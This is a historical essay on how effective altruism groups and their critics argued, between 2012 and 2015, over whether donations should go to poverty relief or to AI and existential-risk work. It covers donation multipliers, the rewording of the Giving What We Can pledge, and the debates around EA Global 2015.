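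Suppose that each dollar given to 80,000 Hours raises *m* dollars, and that a share *s* of this goes to existential risk. A donor who cares about nothing else should give to 80,000 Hours if *m* × *s* is more than 1. If *s* is 34 per cent, she needs:

***m* > 1 ÷ 0.34 ≈ 2.9**

A donor can accept a lower multiplier if they think poverty charities also do some good, but needs a higher one if they think those charities do harm, perhaps because the people saved will eat meat.

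### From members to money

The figure of 2.9 assumes that the 34 per cent of members who favoured existential risk would give 34 per cent of the money. The 26 members in the survey were pledging an average of $1 million each, but the average doesn't show how evenly the pledges were spread. Suppose one member expected to make a fortune in finance and pledged half the total, while the other 25 split the rest equally. If he was one of the nine or so who favoured existential risk, that cause would get 66 per cent of the money and the necessary multiplier would fall to 1.5. If he favoured something else, existential risk would get 18 per cent and the multiplier would rise to 5.6.

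MacAskill, posting as wdmacaskill, answered more questions on 20 November 2012. He did not expect the 34 per cent to last and guessed that the long-run share would be about 10 per cent. Quite a few early members had come from the network of people already worried about existential risk, and others would have joined Giving What We Can if they had cared more about poverty. With a share of 10 per cent, the multiplier has to exceed 10. 80,000 Hours could also take credit only for extra money, and members who already planned to give to existential risk might have done so without it.

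Other evidence pointed towards a larger share. MacAskill had noticed the most dedicated members were also more likely to worry about existential risk, so they might give a disproportionate amount. Some members accepted the arguments but knew of no charity they thought good enough, and he thought the share would rise considerably if GiveWell ever recommended one.

A reader called lukeprog asked whether the Centre had studied how people's values change over time. He had seen would-be philanthropists spend their money on keeping up with the neighbours instead. He thought this happened a lot among supporters of the Singularity Institute (later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) and wondered if it was less common among people who gave to the poor. Todd replied that 80,000 Hours had not looked into the question in depth, but he hoped that public commitments and like-minded friends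 would help.

The multiplier needed matters less if the actual one is enormous. MacAskill had not published a figure for 80,000 Hours, though he said early estimates were even better than those for Giving What We Can. The table uses the Giving What We Can figures to show how many dollars would go to work on existential risk for each dollar donated. The middle column spreads the $130 of future gifts evenly over 40 years. Discounted at 20 per cent a year, the rate MacAskill tentatively suggested for the Centre's income, those gifts have a present value of about $16.

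| Share going to existential risk | Gifts already made ($8) | Future gifts added, discounted ($24) | Future gifts added at full value ($138) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34% | $2.70 | $8.20 | $47 |
| 10% | $0.80 | $2.40 | $14 |

On these figures, a donor does better by giving to 80,000 Hours in every case except when existential risk gets 10 per cent and only past gifts count. So the argument holds even if the share is much smaller than 34 per cent, provided members keep giving for decades. It also depends on a dollar spent on staff achieving as much as a dollar's worth of volunteer time, which MacAskill did not test in his estimate.

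### What the Centre planned to do itself

In the same answers, MacAskill said that Giving What We Can would stay limited to poverty, while 80,000 Hours was open to any cause, though it had not yet really discussed existential risk. He thought it "not unlikely" that a separate existential risk organisation would be set up in the medium term.

The Centre could also use only a limited amount of money. After counting expected income, the four organisations were about $165,000 short of their basic budgets, and 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can could comfortably have spent another $30,000 each. The donor with £1 million, then worth about $1.6 million, would have given them about seven times as much as they could use. MacAskill proposed to pass any surplus to outside charities, divided between causes in the proportions that donors would have chosen. If 70 per cent of the money would otherwise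 have gone to poverty, 70 per cent of the surplus would go to the Against Malaria Foundation, and existential risk would get its share in the same way.

### The critics in Cambridge

Early in 2013 MacAskill gave a short talk in Cambridge, and several LessWrong readers who heard it left with a lower opinion of the Centre. One of them, Jonathan, set out their doubts in *CEA does not seem to be credibly high impact*. Alexey Morgunov and Adam Casey commented on a draft, but Casey, an intern at the Centre, made clear that he did not endorse the finished piece.

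Jonathan reported that Giving What We Can's website showed a total of £72.68 million from 291 members, or about £250,000 each. Allowing for members who dropped out, he calculated that those who stayed would have to give about £10,000 a year. Anyone giving a tenth of their income would need to earn £100,000 a year to give that much.

MacAskill answered that some members had promised far more than a tenth. He had pledged everything he earned above £20,000 a year. Because he expected to earn at least £42,000 on average, he put his lifetime pledge at over £1 million, and 73 pledges of that size would account for the whole total. The staff calculated each pledge from the member's age, promised percentage and expected earnings. For members who kept their earnings private, the staff had used the average for the other members, but they switched to the average for the member's country after a new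 member with very large expected earnings made the first figure look too high. MacAskill wrote that the total recorded what people had promised and was never meant to measure the charity's impact.

He said that some of the errors in the rest of the post "border on embarrassing". Jonathan had guessed that Giving What We Can had six researchers, but the two charities together had averaged 3.7 paid staff over the previous six months. Jonathan had also complained that the Centre offered no credible model of its impact, but he had never asked for the spreadsheet that MacAskill had publicly offered to email to anyone. One error came from MacAskill, who had misspoken in Cambridge about how many Oxford students were on the mailing list.

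The critics also asked whether it would be easier to make Giving What We Can 17,000 times larger or to double the effectiveness of the World Bank, which they said handled about $43 billion a year. MacAskill thought this was the wrong question, because even if doubling the Bank's effectiveness was the easier of two nearly impossible tasks, an extra hour of his time might do more good if he spent it recruiting members. Growth could also bring influence. Publicity for Giving What We Can had already allowed Ord to speak about aid to British ministers, the World Health Organization and the World Bank itself.

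MacAskill was right about most of the facts, but the exchange did not answer a donor's main question, which was what the next dollar would achieve. His figures of $8 and $130 were averages over everything the charity had done so far. Jonathan had said that he would examine the effect of the next dollar, but he did not. MacAskill agreed that the issue was very important. He joked that if 99.9 per cent of the Centre's value came from him, an extra dollar would achieve much less than the average, but he did not estimate how much less.

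He also explained why 80,000 Hours had weakened its members' declaration. The declaration had never mentioned poverty, although Jonathan remembered it as a promise to reduce global poverty. An early version committed members to give a tenth of their time or money to whichever causes they believed would do the most good. Members now only had to intend to use their careers, "at least in part", to improve the world effectively. MacAskill expected this change to bring in more people who made big changes to their lives, although they would be a smaller proportion of the membership. The 26 members in the 2012 survey were therefore probably more committed than later members.

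### MacAskill's advice at the end of 2013

LessWrong readers returned to the subject that December and discussed whether a donation would do more good at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the Future of Humanity Institute, the Centre for Effective Altruism or the Center for Applied Rationality, a Californian organisation that teaches reasoning skills. The date comes from *The Future of Humanity Institute could make use*, which places the discussion at "last Christmas", and from a post of 30 December 2013 in which MacAskill repeated part of his argument.

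He made much the same case for the Centre as before, but without the survey. He argued that donations would predictably enlarge the effective altruism community, that a good proportion of its members took the long-run future very seriously, and that some of them would go on to fund or work for the two research institutes. He thought it plausible that a dollar given to the Centre did significantly more than a dollar's worth of good by reducing existential risk, and he reminded readers that he was a founder and trustee.

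The Centre had also begun its talks with the British government about dangerous technologies, including AI. Another comment in the discussion, also apparently by MacAskill, attributed these meetings to press coverage of Giving What We Can. If so, a poverty charity's reputation had helped the group secure government meetings about AI.

MacAskill ranked a newer organisation, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, above both research institutes. The centre had very narrowly missed a grant of about $10 million. It needed about $70,000 to pay someone to manage its programme and apply for more grants, and he thought this would give it a significant chance of raising between $1 million and $10 million. A 7 per cent chance of raising $1 million, or a 0.7 per cent chance of $10 million, would be enough to recover the $70,000 in expectation.

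All of that money would go to existential risk, which made Cambridge a strong rival to the meta-charities. If the $70,000 bought a 20 per cent chance of $5 million, each dollar would raise about $14 for existential risk on average. To match that, 80,000 Hours would have to multiply donations by 42 if a third of its members' money went to that cause, and by about 140 if a tenth did.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the manager of the Future of Humanity Institute, explained in the same discussion that grants and companies supplied about 80 per cent of its money. Donations were especially useful because they paid for work that the grants did not allow. Even so, he did not want his institute to draw too much money away from organisations with fewer potential funders.

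MacAskill combined these views in his own giving. In *Where I'm giving and why*, MacAskill (2013) explained that he had divided his donations in two. Half went to the Against Malaria Foundation, two deworming charities, the nutrition charity Project Healthy Children, and the Copenhagen Consensus Center, which compares solutions to global problems. He chose these because his giving partly represented the Centre for Effective Altruism and he wanted to show support for very cost-effective work outside the movement. He gave the other half to the Centre itself, which he thought had the highest expected value as long as it was free to spend the money on newer projects, such as its work with the government.

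He admitted that it seemed "an awful coincidence" that his own organisation had come first. If he had had $70,000 to give and an assurance that nobody else would pay for the post, he would have chosen the Cambridge centre. Small donors did not have that option, because the centre could not get a proportionate share of a manager's work for a fiftieth of the salary.

By the end of 2013 MacAskill was openly telling readers that he did not think the malaria and deworming charities offered the best expected value, but he did not say how AI compared with other existential risks.

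### The promise to the poor

Giving What We Can had less freedom than MacAskill because its members had promised to give to a particular cause for the rest of their careers. The charity rewrote that promise twice in 2014.

| Wording on the website by | What organisations would use the money for |
|---|---|
| July 2011 | To "fight poverty in developing countries" |
| June 2014 | To "help people in developing countries, now and in the years to come" |
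| January 2015 | To "improve the lives of others, now and in the years to come" |

The first change, made some time after early February 2014, seems to have caused no public argument. It allowed members to count donations to charities that saved lives without making anybody richer, and to charities that helped people not yet born.

On 22 October 2014 Hutchinson (2014), in *Should Giving What We Can change its Pledge?*, asked effective altruists about the second change, which would remove all mention of the developing world. Members would still promise to give at least a tenth of their income, until they retired, to the organisations that could use it most effectively. Giving What We Can would keep its mission and branding and still assess only poverty charities, defined broadly enough to include some that worked on climate change. The main difference would be that members could keep the promise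 by giving to an animal charity.

Hutchinson did not expect the change to matter much to people who worried about the far future, because the pledge already covered future people. A member who believed that biological terrorism was the greatest danger to the poor could give to an organisation that tried to prevent it.

The same reasoning would apply to AI safety. In the earlier example, £1 million spent on AI safety research saved an expected 700 people already alive, compared with 300 if given to health charities. About five-sixths of the world's people lived in developing countries, so about 580 of the 700 would be there. A donor who believed those guesses could give to AI safety and still meet the literal terms of the June 2014 pledge.

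A reader named Paul thought this interpretation was plausible in some cases and a stretch in others. The best way to help people over the next century might differ from the best way to help them over the very long run, when the phrase "developing countries" would no longer mean much. He would not want to defend such a reading of his own promise, and thought many people would see it as deliberate misrepresentation. This was a good reason to change the wording, even if the change did not affect where anyone gave.

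### The argument over cause neutrality

Hutchinson argued for the change partly because Singer and MacAskill both had books on effective altruism coming out the next year, and the charity feared that people would call themselves effective altruists without doing anything different. If all effective altruists promised to give a tenth of their income, the name would come with a clear minimum standard.

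She also appealed to cause neutrality. A member might start with poverty and later decide that ending factory farming would do more good. Under the existing pledge, that member would have to leave, even if they still wanted to give a tenth of their income to the most effective charities. Several people wrote that they had refused to sign for this reason. One of them gave to poverty charities and expected to continue, but often changed their mind and did not want to be bound by an old promise.

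Opponents doubted that these extra signatures were worth much, because someone who already gave a tenth to animal charities and would go on doing so raised no extra money by signing. A supporter replied that a promise makes people more likely to keep giving. If 20 such donors signed and each became ten percentage points more likely to give for life, the charity would gain the equivalent of two lifelong donors. It would lose more than that if the vaguer wording put off three people who would otherwise have started giving. Hutchinson's side planned to test the wording on newcomers but had no results yet.

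The comment with the most votes came from a forum member whom others called Gregory. He argued that nearly all morally serious people approve of helping the very poor, while far fewer approve of the movement's other causes. In his view, work on poverty therefore attracted people who were only half persuaded by effective altruism, and they kept the movement from becoming insular and overconfident. He feared that the charity would gradually erode its mission for the sake of people who considered poverty a distraction.

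Another member, AlasdairGives, objected that the new wording would let a cause qualify on a philosophical argument alone, and that evangelical churches could then claim to do the most good. He had joined to support work that demonstrably helped people alive today. A defender of the change answered that people could already hold bizarre beliefs about how to help the poor. They could, but the charity's focus on tested poverty programmes had discouraged people with such beliefs from joining.

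In the comments on *Should Giving What We Can change its pledge*, one person claimed that much of the Centre's management thought existential risk, animals or other speculative causes mattered more than poverty. The claim made people who recruited members in the name of the poor look untrustworthy, though another commenter doubted it. The same critic said that Giving What We Can already included many donors to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Someone replied on the charity's behalf that it had 644 members, and that the institute ranked 42nd of the 43 charities they had supported. Members could give anywhere that fitted a sincere reading of the pledge.

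A third of the 80,000 Hours members in MacAskill's 2012 survey planned to give to existential risk, but in this ranking the best-known AI safety charity received almost nothing from members of Giving What We Can, which recruited people to fight poverty. How much a meta-charity raised for AI depended heavily on whom it recruited.

Nobody knew what most members wanted. A commenter called Arrowind recalled that many people in the members' Facebook group had been unhappy with the proposal, and suspected the charity of pushing it through regardless. The charity replied that responses from the group and its mailing list were "around evenly split". Jess Whittlestone argued that people who object are more likely to speak up, which would mean support was stronger than it looked. Others said they found it awkward to disagree with a proposal from people they liked. These two effects work in opposite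 directions, and counting the people who volunteered an opinion does not reveal which was larger.

The charity considered several alternatives. A separate organisation could have run a cause-neutral pledge, but it would have needed to build its own community and records. Offering two pledges might have confused people, as an earlier promise to give from future pay rises had. The movement also had an online registry where anyone could record plans to give to any cause. Opponents thought this already solved the problem, while Hutchinson thought it would appeal mainly to people already committed.

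Some time between 27 November 2014 and 7 January 2015, the charity adopted the new pledge exactly as Hutchinson had proposed it. Members now promised their money "to whichever organisations can most effectively use it to improve the lives of others". Someone who thought AI safety organisations met that description could sign without having to explain how their research helped developing countries.

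The worry about confusion proved reasonable. Giving What We Can's *Our Mistakes* lists "mixed messages and unclear communication about the Pledge" between 2014 and 2017. Years later, *Contra the Giving What We Can pledge* complained that the charity's recommendations still largely matched GiveWell's, although the pledge no longer mentioned poverty. It compared this to packing for a camping trip in Nevada, deciding the day before to go to Alaska instead, and changing only the map.

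## How the priority was presented and attacked in 2015

The two books that had helped persuade Hutchinson to change the pledge came out in 2015, Singer's *The Most Good You Can Do* in May and MacAskill's *Doing Good Better* in August. The Centre for Effective Altruism also published a handbook that year and held the movement's largest conference so far at Google's offices in California. Newcomers who read MacAskill's book learned mostly how to choose charities, careers and purchases, while those who attended the conference heard Elon Musk call AI the biggest existential risk he could see.

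### The books and the handbook

The philosopher Amia Srinivasan reviewed *Doing Good Better* for the London Review of Books that September. Her review, *Stop the Robot Apocalypse*, explained the book's method at length. MacAskill measures benefits in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. One QALY is a year in full health. A year of a blind person's life is worth 0.4 on the scale he uses, so curing a blind 20-year-old who lives to 70 gains 30 QALYs (0.6 × 50). He then asks what one more pound or one more worker would add, and what would have happened without them. A doctor in a poor country might save the equivalent of 300 lives in a career, but somebody else would have saved most of those people. A financier who gives the Against Malaria Foundation $50,000 a year for 40 years, at $3,400 a life, saves about 580 people who would otherwise have died.

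The book also showed readers how to value an attempt that will probably fail. Its example was an Oxford student of politics, philosophy and economics who was considering standing for Parliament. MacAskill put the historical odds of success for ambitious students on her course at one in thirty, estimated the resources an average MP controls, and valued her attempt at £8 million. If he simply multiplied the odds by the value of a seat, he took a seat to be worth about £240 million. Bostrom's case for preventing extinction uses the same multiplication with a far smaller chance and a far larger benefit. But MacAskill could base his odds on how many such students had become MPs, and there was no similar record of how often research had prevented a machine from destroying humanity.

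Srinivasan's discussion of AI drew on a press report of the conference and quoted nothing on the subject from the book. She named cost-effective philanthropy, global poverty and career choice as the issues MacAskill cared about most, although he had written on the movement's forum in 2013 that he thought his own organisation was a better use of money than malaria nets. Halfway through reading the book, she set up a regular donation to GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor households in Kenya and Uganda. She said Singer's book repeated his old call for people in rich countries to overhaul the way they live.

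*The Effective Altruism Handbook*, edited by Ryan Carey (2015), included extinction but gave it little space. The book collected 24 short pieces over about 135 pages. The essay on extinction by Beckstead, Singer and Wage, which did not mention AI when it first appeared, took up seven pages. A description of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute by Muehlhauser, then its director, took up three. GiveWell's account of its top charities took up more than twenty.

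In their introduction, Singer and MacAskill listed extreme poverty, ill health, climate change, gender inequality, animal suffering and the risk of war as examples of the world's problems. They noted one chapter's argument that reducing existential risk "might be the most important cause", but did not mention AI. They described a regular donation to a GiveWell charity as the easiest way to start having an impact.

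Ord was more direct with an academic audience in Cambridge that April. In the abstract of his Centre for the Study of Existential Risk lecture, *Will we cause our own extinction?*, he used the fossil record to put the risk of extinction from all natural causes below 1 per cent a century, and probably below 0.1 per cent. He argued that human activity currently produced at least ten times as much risk as nature. The human risk could still be small, since the natural risk might be far below 0.1 per cent, and Ord acknowledged that it was very difficult to set either an upper or a lower limit on the risk from human activity.

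80,000 Hours was moving towards AI as well. Gleiberman cites 2015 pieces by Jess Whittlestone and Robert Wiblin as examples of leading organisations giving AI or existential risk a prominent place. She finds that "AI/x-risk" consistently topped 80,000 Hours' list of the world's most pressing problems from 2016. Because she treats the two as one category, her date does not establish when AI first outranked other threats to human survival.

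### The conference at Google

Effective Altruism Global ran from 31 July to 2 August 2015. According to HuffPost's *Elon Musk, Superintelligence, and Maximizing Social Good*, an attendee's report, more than 400 people came, up from 60 at the first such gathering in 2013. The organisers admitted roughly equal numbers of committed members, looser supporters, and people who were new to the movement or merely curious about it.

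The main event was a panel on superintelligence. Daniel Dewey of the Future of Humanity Institute chaired it, and the speakers were Musk, Bostrom, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher at Berkeley. Musk complained that researchers were racing to build superintelligence without asking what would happen if they succeeded. Russell ended the discussion by arguing that AI researchers should take it for granted that their work should benefit humanity, just as doctors take it for granted that theirs should heal people.

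Bostrom also gave a talk called "Astronomical Stakes". *Nick Bostrom* (EA Global, 2015) describes the talk's subject as the opportunity cost of delaying technology, the starting point of his 2003 paper on astronomical waste. MacAskill opened the conference with what *Will MacAskill opening talk 2015* calls an introduction to effective altruism, its virtues and its history. In his closing speech he looked forward to progress on the "biggest, most neglected and most tractable problems in the world", the three tests GiveWell and 80,000 Hours used to compare causes. *EA Global Videos* (2015) does not list Ord as a speaker. At a smaller conference in Melbourne later that month, Bowerman spoke about pandemics and superintelligence together.

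Dylan Matthews, a journalist who sympathised with the movement, spoke on a panel about the media at the conference and left worried. In Vox's *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015), he wrote that effective altruism had begun by fighting poverty and was turning into a way of funding computer science research. Several people there had told him that global poverty was a "rounding error" compared with AI. Srinivasan, relying on his article, wrote that talk of existential risks dominated much of the event.

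The number of sessions on each topic does not support this. Of about thirty sessions in *EA Global Videos*, three had titles about existential risk or superintelligence, while others covered poverty, animals, policy and running local groups. But one of the three featured Musk, and the programme does not show what people argued about outside the sessions. Another attendee later recalled hearing people argue for AI in the way Matthews described.

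Hutchinson and a colleague at the Centre for Effective Altruism replied in *Effective altruism is a big tent*. They wrote that people who focused on AI were a minority, though one whose arguments deserved attention, and that dismissing the suffering of the poor was "not defensible". They added that relieving poverty has lasting effects, because healthier and better educated people are more productive and less likely to end up in conflict.

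This was a decent answer to a rude remark, but it did not address the arithmetic behind the remark. A person can care a great deal about the poor and still calculate that preventing extinction is worth trillions of times more. To show the calculation was wrong, Hutchinson and her colleague would have had to estimate how much poverty relief does for humanity's long-term survival, or reject one of Bostrom's premises.

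### Matthews on guessed probabilities

Matthews attacked the calculation. The version he had heard, which Boing Boing (2015) reprinted, begins with the 108 billion people who have lived so far. If humanity lasts another 50 million years on current trends, the total will reach about 3 quadrillion, and everyone up to 2015 will make up 0.0036 per cent of it. Bostrom's larger estimate of 10⁵² future lives assumes interstellar travel and minds that run on computers. Bostrom wrote that even if that figure had only a 1 per cent chance of being right, cutting the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives.

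Anyone who multiplies this out gets a different answer:

**10⁵² lives × 0.01 × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ lives**

A hundred billion times a billion is 10²⁰, so Bostrom's sentence understates his own result by a factor of ten billion. An error that large would invalidate most calculations, but correcting this one doesn't change his conclusion. His supporters could take this as a sign that the conclusion was robust, while Matthews could take it to mean that the conclusion didn't depend on the numbers.

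Matthews complained that such logic could "defend just about anything". Suppose a wizard promises to save humanity from extinction in return for $10. Even if the chance that he is telling the truth is tiny, multiplying it by 10⁵² lives gives an expected benefit far greater than $10 could otherwise achieve. This is a version of Pascal's mugging. Matthews also pointed out that nobody knew what a $1,000 gift to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would do. It might cut the risk by about 10⁻¹⁷, which would make it a brilliant donation, or by about 10⁻⁶⁶, which would make it worthless, and he did not believe that anyone could tell the difference.

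The blogger Scott Alexander (2015), in *Stop Adding Zeroes*, answered that people could easily tell the difference, because nothing anybody worries about has a probability of 10⁻⁶⁶. He imagined a researcher about to switch on a dangerous machine. A tornado sucks the man into the air, a meteorite hits him, terrorists blow up the building he lands on, and he has won the lottery twice in a row, all on the day that newspapers report a perfect tie between Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders. Alexander multiplied rough odds for each event and got 10⁻⁶⁵. Anyone who puts the chance of a $1,000 donation saving the world at 10⁻⁶⁶ must therefore think this series of events ten times as likely to save it.

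The joke is an adequate reply to 10⁻⁶⁶, the smaller of Matthews's two numbers, but the larger deserves more attention than it got. The table multiplies each chance by three estimates of the lives at stake. Its last row uses the earlier worked example, in which £1 million of AI safety research cut the risk by one in ten million, scaled down to $1,000 (about £650 at the time). For comparison, $1,000 spent on malaria nets at MacAskill's price saves about 0.3 lives.

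| Cut in risk from $1,000 | Lives saved if 10⁵² are at stake | If 10¹⁶ are at stake | If only the 7 billion then alive count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶⁶ | 10⁻¹⁴ | 10⁻⁵⁰ | 7 × 10⁻⁵⁷ |
| 10⁻¹⁷ | 10³⁵ | 0.1 | 7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 6.5 × 10⁻¹¹ (earlier example) | 6.5 × 10⁴¹ | 650,000 | 0.45 |

Matthews's donation is "brilliant" only if computers will one day run 10⁵² lives. On Bostrom's estimate for the Earth alone, it does a third as much good as a donation for nets. A donor who thinks her chance is closer to the one in the last row doesn't need the 10⁵² figure, and can argue from numbers that a sceptic might at least discuss. People at the conference who argued from infinitesimal chances chose the least believable version of the argument.

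Alexander claimed that people who worried about AI neither depended on that version nor used it often. Carey, the handbook's editor, made a similar claim in *A response to Matthews on AI Risk* and pointed out that Yudkowsky had presented Pascal's mugging as a puzzle, not as advice. But Bostrom's sentence about a billionth of a billionth is an argument from a tiny chance, and an attendee who commented on Carey's post had heard the same reasoning at the conference. The attendee thought Matthews saw no evidence for choosing one small probability over another, and so objected when people who had chosen one belittled every other cause.

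Carey mainly argued that Matthews had confused being unsure with being sceptical. Matthews doubted whether human-level AI was possible, whether intelligence alone would let a machine rule over people, and whether AI might remain a tool with no aims of its own. Carey answered each doubt, arguing, for example, that humans dominate other animals through intelligence and that a powerful enough tool would let its owner dominate everyone else. But he argued that even someone who rejected his answers and felt completely unsure should give each claim a probability near 50 per cent, not near 10⁻¹⁵.

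He was right about claims of that kind, since even odds on each of ten separate steps still give a chance of only about one in a thousand. Estimating the effect of a donation is different, because the donor must also estimate her share of the work and whether the work is useful. A commenter asked for evidence that anyone had a credible chance of changing the outcome. A defender of AI safety conceded that this was harder. The field had some interesting theory, millions of dollars from "eccentric billionaires", a popular book and meetings with governments, but none of these yet showed how to make AI safe. Another reply suggested starting from the record of earlier attempts to make technologies safer. That would have given donors some evidence, but nobody in the discussion provided the record.

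Matthews also suspected that AI safety work might be self-defeating, because the obvious way to study dangerous AI is to do more AI research. Carey replied that the aim was to advance safety faster than raw capability, and that it would be odd if strategy, forecasting and talks with politicians all increased the danger too. It would be, but a donation could do harm even if only some of them backfired. Alexander's tornado example shows that a donation's effect is unlikely to be as small as 10⁻⁶⁶, but not whether the effect is positive.

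Matthews also complained that the argument assumes unborn people count as much as the living. Carey answered that if the next dozen generations each counted for a tenth as much as people alive now, they would together outweigh the present. If generations are equal in size, their combined weight is 12 × 0.1, or 1.2 times that of the present generation. This makes concern for the future look quite ordinary, but it only slightly more than doubles the value of preventing extinction, which is too small an increase to justify a donation whose chance of success was 10⁻¹⁷.

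Alexander's last example was asteroids. Astronomers can estimate the yearly chance of a giant impact fairly well, it is far above 10⁻⁶⁶, and Bostrom's argument applies to it as much as to AI. If Matthews accepted the argument for asteroids, he could not reject it on principle for AI. But the example also helps Matthews, because an argument that works equally well for asteroids and AI cannot explain why Musk's panel was about AI. Alexander gave less than a third of his donations to work on existential risk, and admitted he could not justify such a low share except as a way of staying sane. He agreed that the subject was not the most useful public face of the movement.

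### Whether computer scientists had an interest

Matthews also criticized the movement's motives. He found it very white, very male and full of people from the technology industry, and wrote that "the computer science majors have convinced each other" that computer science research was the best way to save the world. He worried about meta-charity for a similar reason, since a movement can become very good at expanding itself without helping anyone. *My expected value is bigger than yours (from Vox)*, a 2021 blog post, quoted his complaint and added that animals needed help too.

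Wiblin (2015) replied that December in *No, CS majors didn't delude themselves*. He recalled that the first people to worry about AI were mostly mathematicians, philosophers and researchers who worked across several fields. He was studying genetics and economics when he became worried himself, and computer scientists had resisted the idea more than people in related subjects. He wrote that the belief did not flatter those who held it, since most of them thought that there might be no solution and that they were unqualified to look for one, and many became anxious or despondent. Almost everyone he knew who now worried about AI had first expected to do good in some other way, such as reducing poverty. A commenter added that a computer scientist who wanted money and glory would do better to believe in working for a profitable company and giving the salary away.

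Wiblin also objected to the critics' logic, because someone who dismisses experts as biased and everyone else as ignorant can never learn from anybody. If chefs and musicians were warning about AI, critics would say that they knew nothing about it. Physicists were among the first to see the danger of nuclear weapons, and their profession was no reason to doubt them.

This is a good argument against ignoring computer scientists altogether, but a reader can still partly discount witnesses who have a stake in the matter. Wiblin's history also came from people he knew, who were by definition the ones the arguments had convinced. The despair he described belonged to the early days. By December 2015 the Future of Life Institute's grants were paying for research by dozens of teams, and someone who believed in AI risk could hope to make a living working on it.

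The charge applies to the Oxford philosophers at least as well as to the computer scientists. The largest of those grants went to a centre under Bostrom, and MacAskill had himself remarked on the coincidence that his organisation came first in his ranking. An interest in the conclusion gives outsiders a reason to check the argument more carefully, but it does not show where the argument fails. Wiblin was right to say that accusations of bias settle little unless someone can measure the biases on both sides. He named one bias that might inflate fears about AI, the common and usually mistaken belief that one is living at a turning point in history.

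### Srinivasan's objection to the outlook

Srinivasan made much of the same case. She repeated Bostrom's arithmetic from Matthews's article, named Musk, Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn as major funders of research on existential risk, and asked who would not want to believe that their work had "overwhelming humanitarian significance". Her remarks on AI itself are brief and partly wrong. She described the movement's favoured solution as more money for AI research, and so for computers, although Carey had explained a month earlier that the aim was to make safety research outpace other AI research. She gave no reason to think the danger improbable, but treated a preference for stopping a "robot apocalypse" over buying malaria nets as a sign of a mistake earlier in the reasoning.

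She thought part of the problem was the wish to quantify everything. MacAskill can estimate the value of a seat in Parliament because Parliament will stay much as it is. To do the same for a career as an anti-capitalist revolutionary, he would have to estimate the chance and the value of an unrecognisable world. As the figures become less certain, the calculation becomes less useful, and people fall back on common sense about what is worth doing. Her example was revolution, but the objection applies equally to Bostrom's galaxies full of simulated minds.

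She could have cited the change in 80,000 Hours' own advice. MacAskill used to argue that the harm a banker does is morally irrelevant, because somebody else would do it if the banker turned the job down. He compared such a banker to Oskar Schindler, who supplied the Nazis with munitions to save 1,200 Jews. By 2015, Srinivasan reported, he and his colleagues had conceded that working out what would otherwise happen was harder than they had thought, and had stopped recommending the parts of banking that he believed cause direct harm.

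Alexander's reply to Matthews contains the best answer to this that an effective altruist gave at the time. He argued that rough numbers can correct common sense when the gap between two options is wider than the likely error. 80,000 Hours estimated that an average doctor in a rich country adds about 4 QALYs a year through her work, and could add 300 by giving away a tenth of her salary. The second figure is 75 times the first, so the first could be fifty times too low and still be smaller. People could argue sensibly about the error in these estimates. For AI the gap was enormous, but so was the possible error, which included the chance of doing harm.

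Srinivasan's deeper objection was that effective altruists reason from no particular person's point of view. Suppose a friend is bereaved, and you could either sit with her or spend the evening earning money for an effective charity. A utilitarian would favour earning the money. A more relaxed effective altruist would let you stay if you had done enough good elsewhere. Srinivasan thought both missed the reason to stay, which is that the person in distress is your friend.

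Srinivasan applied this to MacAskill's story of hugging women with fistula, a childbirth injury, at a hospital in Addis Ababa. He later decided against giving to the hospital's main charitable supporter because he could help more people elsewhere, and it was arbitrary that he had met these women and not others. Srinivasan replied that our families and friends are arbitrary in the same way, and that even a brief embrace may give us a new reason to help.

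The example of the friend is convincing, but it doesn't settle how to divide money already set aside for strangers, which is the decision a ranking of causes is meant to guide. The hospital is a harder case, and a comparison of QALYs will not persuade readers who think MacAskill owed those women something. If personal ties create reasons of this kind, they weaken the argument for AI safety more than the argument for nets, because nobody can have met any of Bostrom's 10⁵² people. A parent who fears AI for her own children's sake would still have a strong reason to want the research done, and the strength of that reason would not depend on how many galaxies their descendants might settle.

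Srinivasan also thought that the movement avoided choosing between demanding the most good possible, which would take far more than a tenth of anyone's income, and asking people only to do some good effectively, which every decent person already agrees with. The pledge does fall between the two, as she saw, but few people who agreed that they should do some good were giving a tenth of their income to the organisations that could use it best.

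Effective altruists received the review politely. *Thread for discussing critical review of Doing Good Better*, where the book's supporters discussed it, called it some of the most thoughtful criticism from outside the movement, noted that Srinivasan had talked at length with MacAskill before publishing, and urged members to learn from it even if they found it frustrating. Srinivasan had already included some of their answers in the review, namely that effective altruism could in principle count justice or self-determination as well as health, and could support a revolution if that would do the most good. These answers partly meet her complaint that the movement leaves unjust institutions alone, but they don't meet her moral objection, because effective altruists would still rank a revolution by its expected results, as they do malaria nets and AI research.

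## Whether the founders changed their minds or held the view from the start

Matthews left the 2015 conference thinking that a movement against poverty was turning into a movement about AI. MacAskill has since told a similar story about himself, saying that arguments slowly persuaded him to focus on the far future. Gleiberman, who wrote her paper as a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, thinks the founders cared about AI and extinction from the beginning and showed the public something else.

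### MacAskill's recollection

MacAskill wrote in *The Case for Longtermism*, "It took me a long time to come around to longtermism." He had spent years raising money for malaria nets and deworming, whose results he could see, and he wrote that the thought of helping unknown future people "initially left me cold". Three simple ideas stayed with him: that people not yet born matter, that they may be very numerous, and that people today can improve their lives. He had most trouble with the last, because he wondered what anyone could do for later generations. He says he changed his mind as he learned about near-future events that could shape the rest of history. He put advanced AI first among the challenges he considered at least as important as climate change.

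The essay ran in the New York Times on 5 August 2022, and MacAskill had adapted it from his book *What We Owe the Future*, according to *The Case for Longtermism in The New York Times* (2022), a post on the movement's forum. He had described his early doubts years before. In 2016 he told a conference of effective altruists that when he met Ord in 2009, he thought Ord insane for worrying about existential risk. So although a writer introducing strange ideas to newspaper readers has a reason to stress that he once found them strange too, MacAskill did not invent his doubts to promote the book.

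The essay does not say when he changed his mind. In the book, he wrote that he had tried to make the case "that would have convinced me a decade ago", which suggests he was still unconvinced in about 2012.

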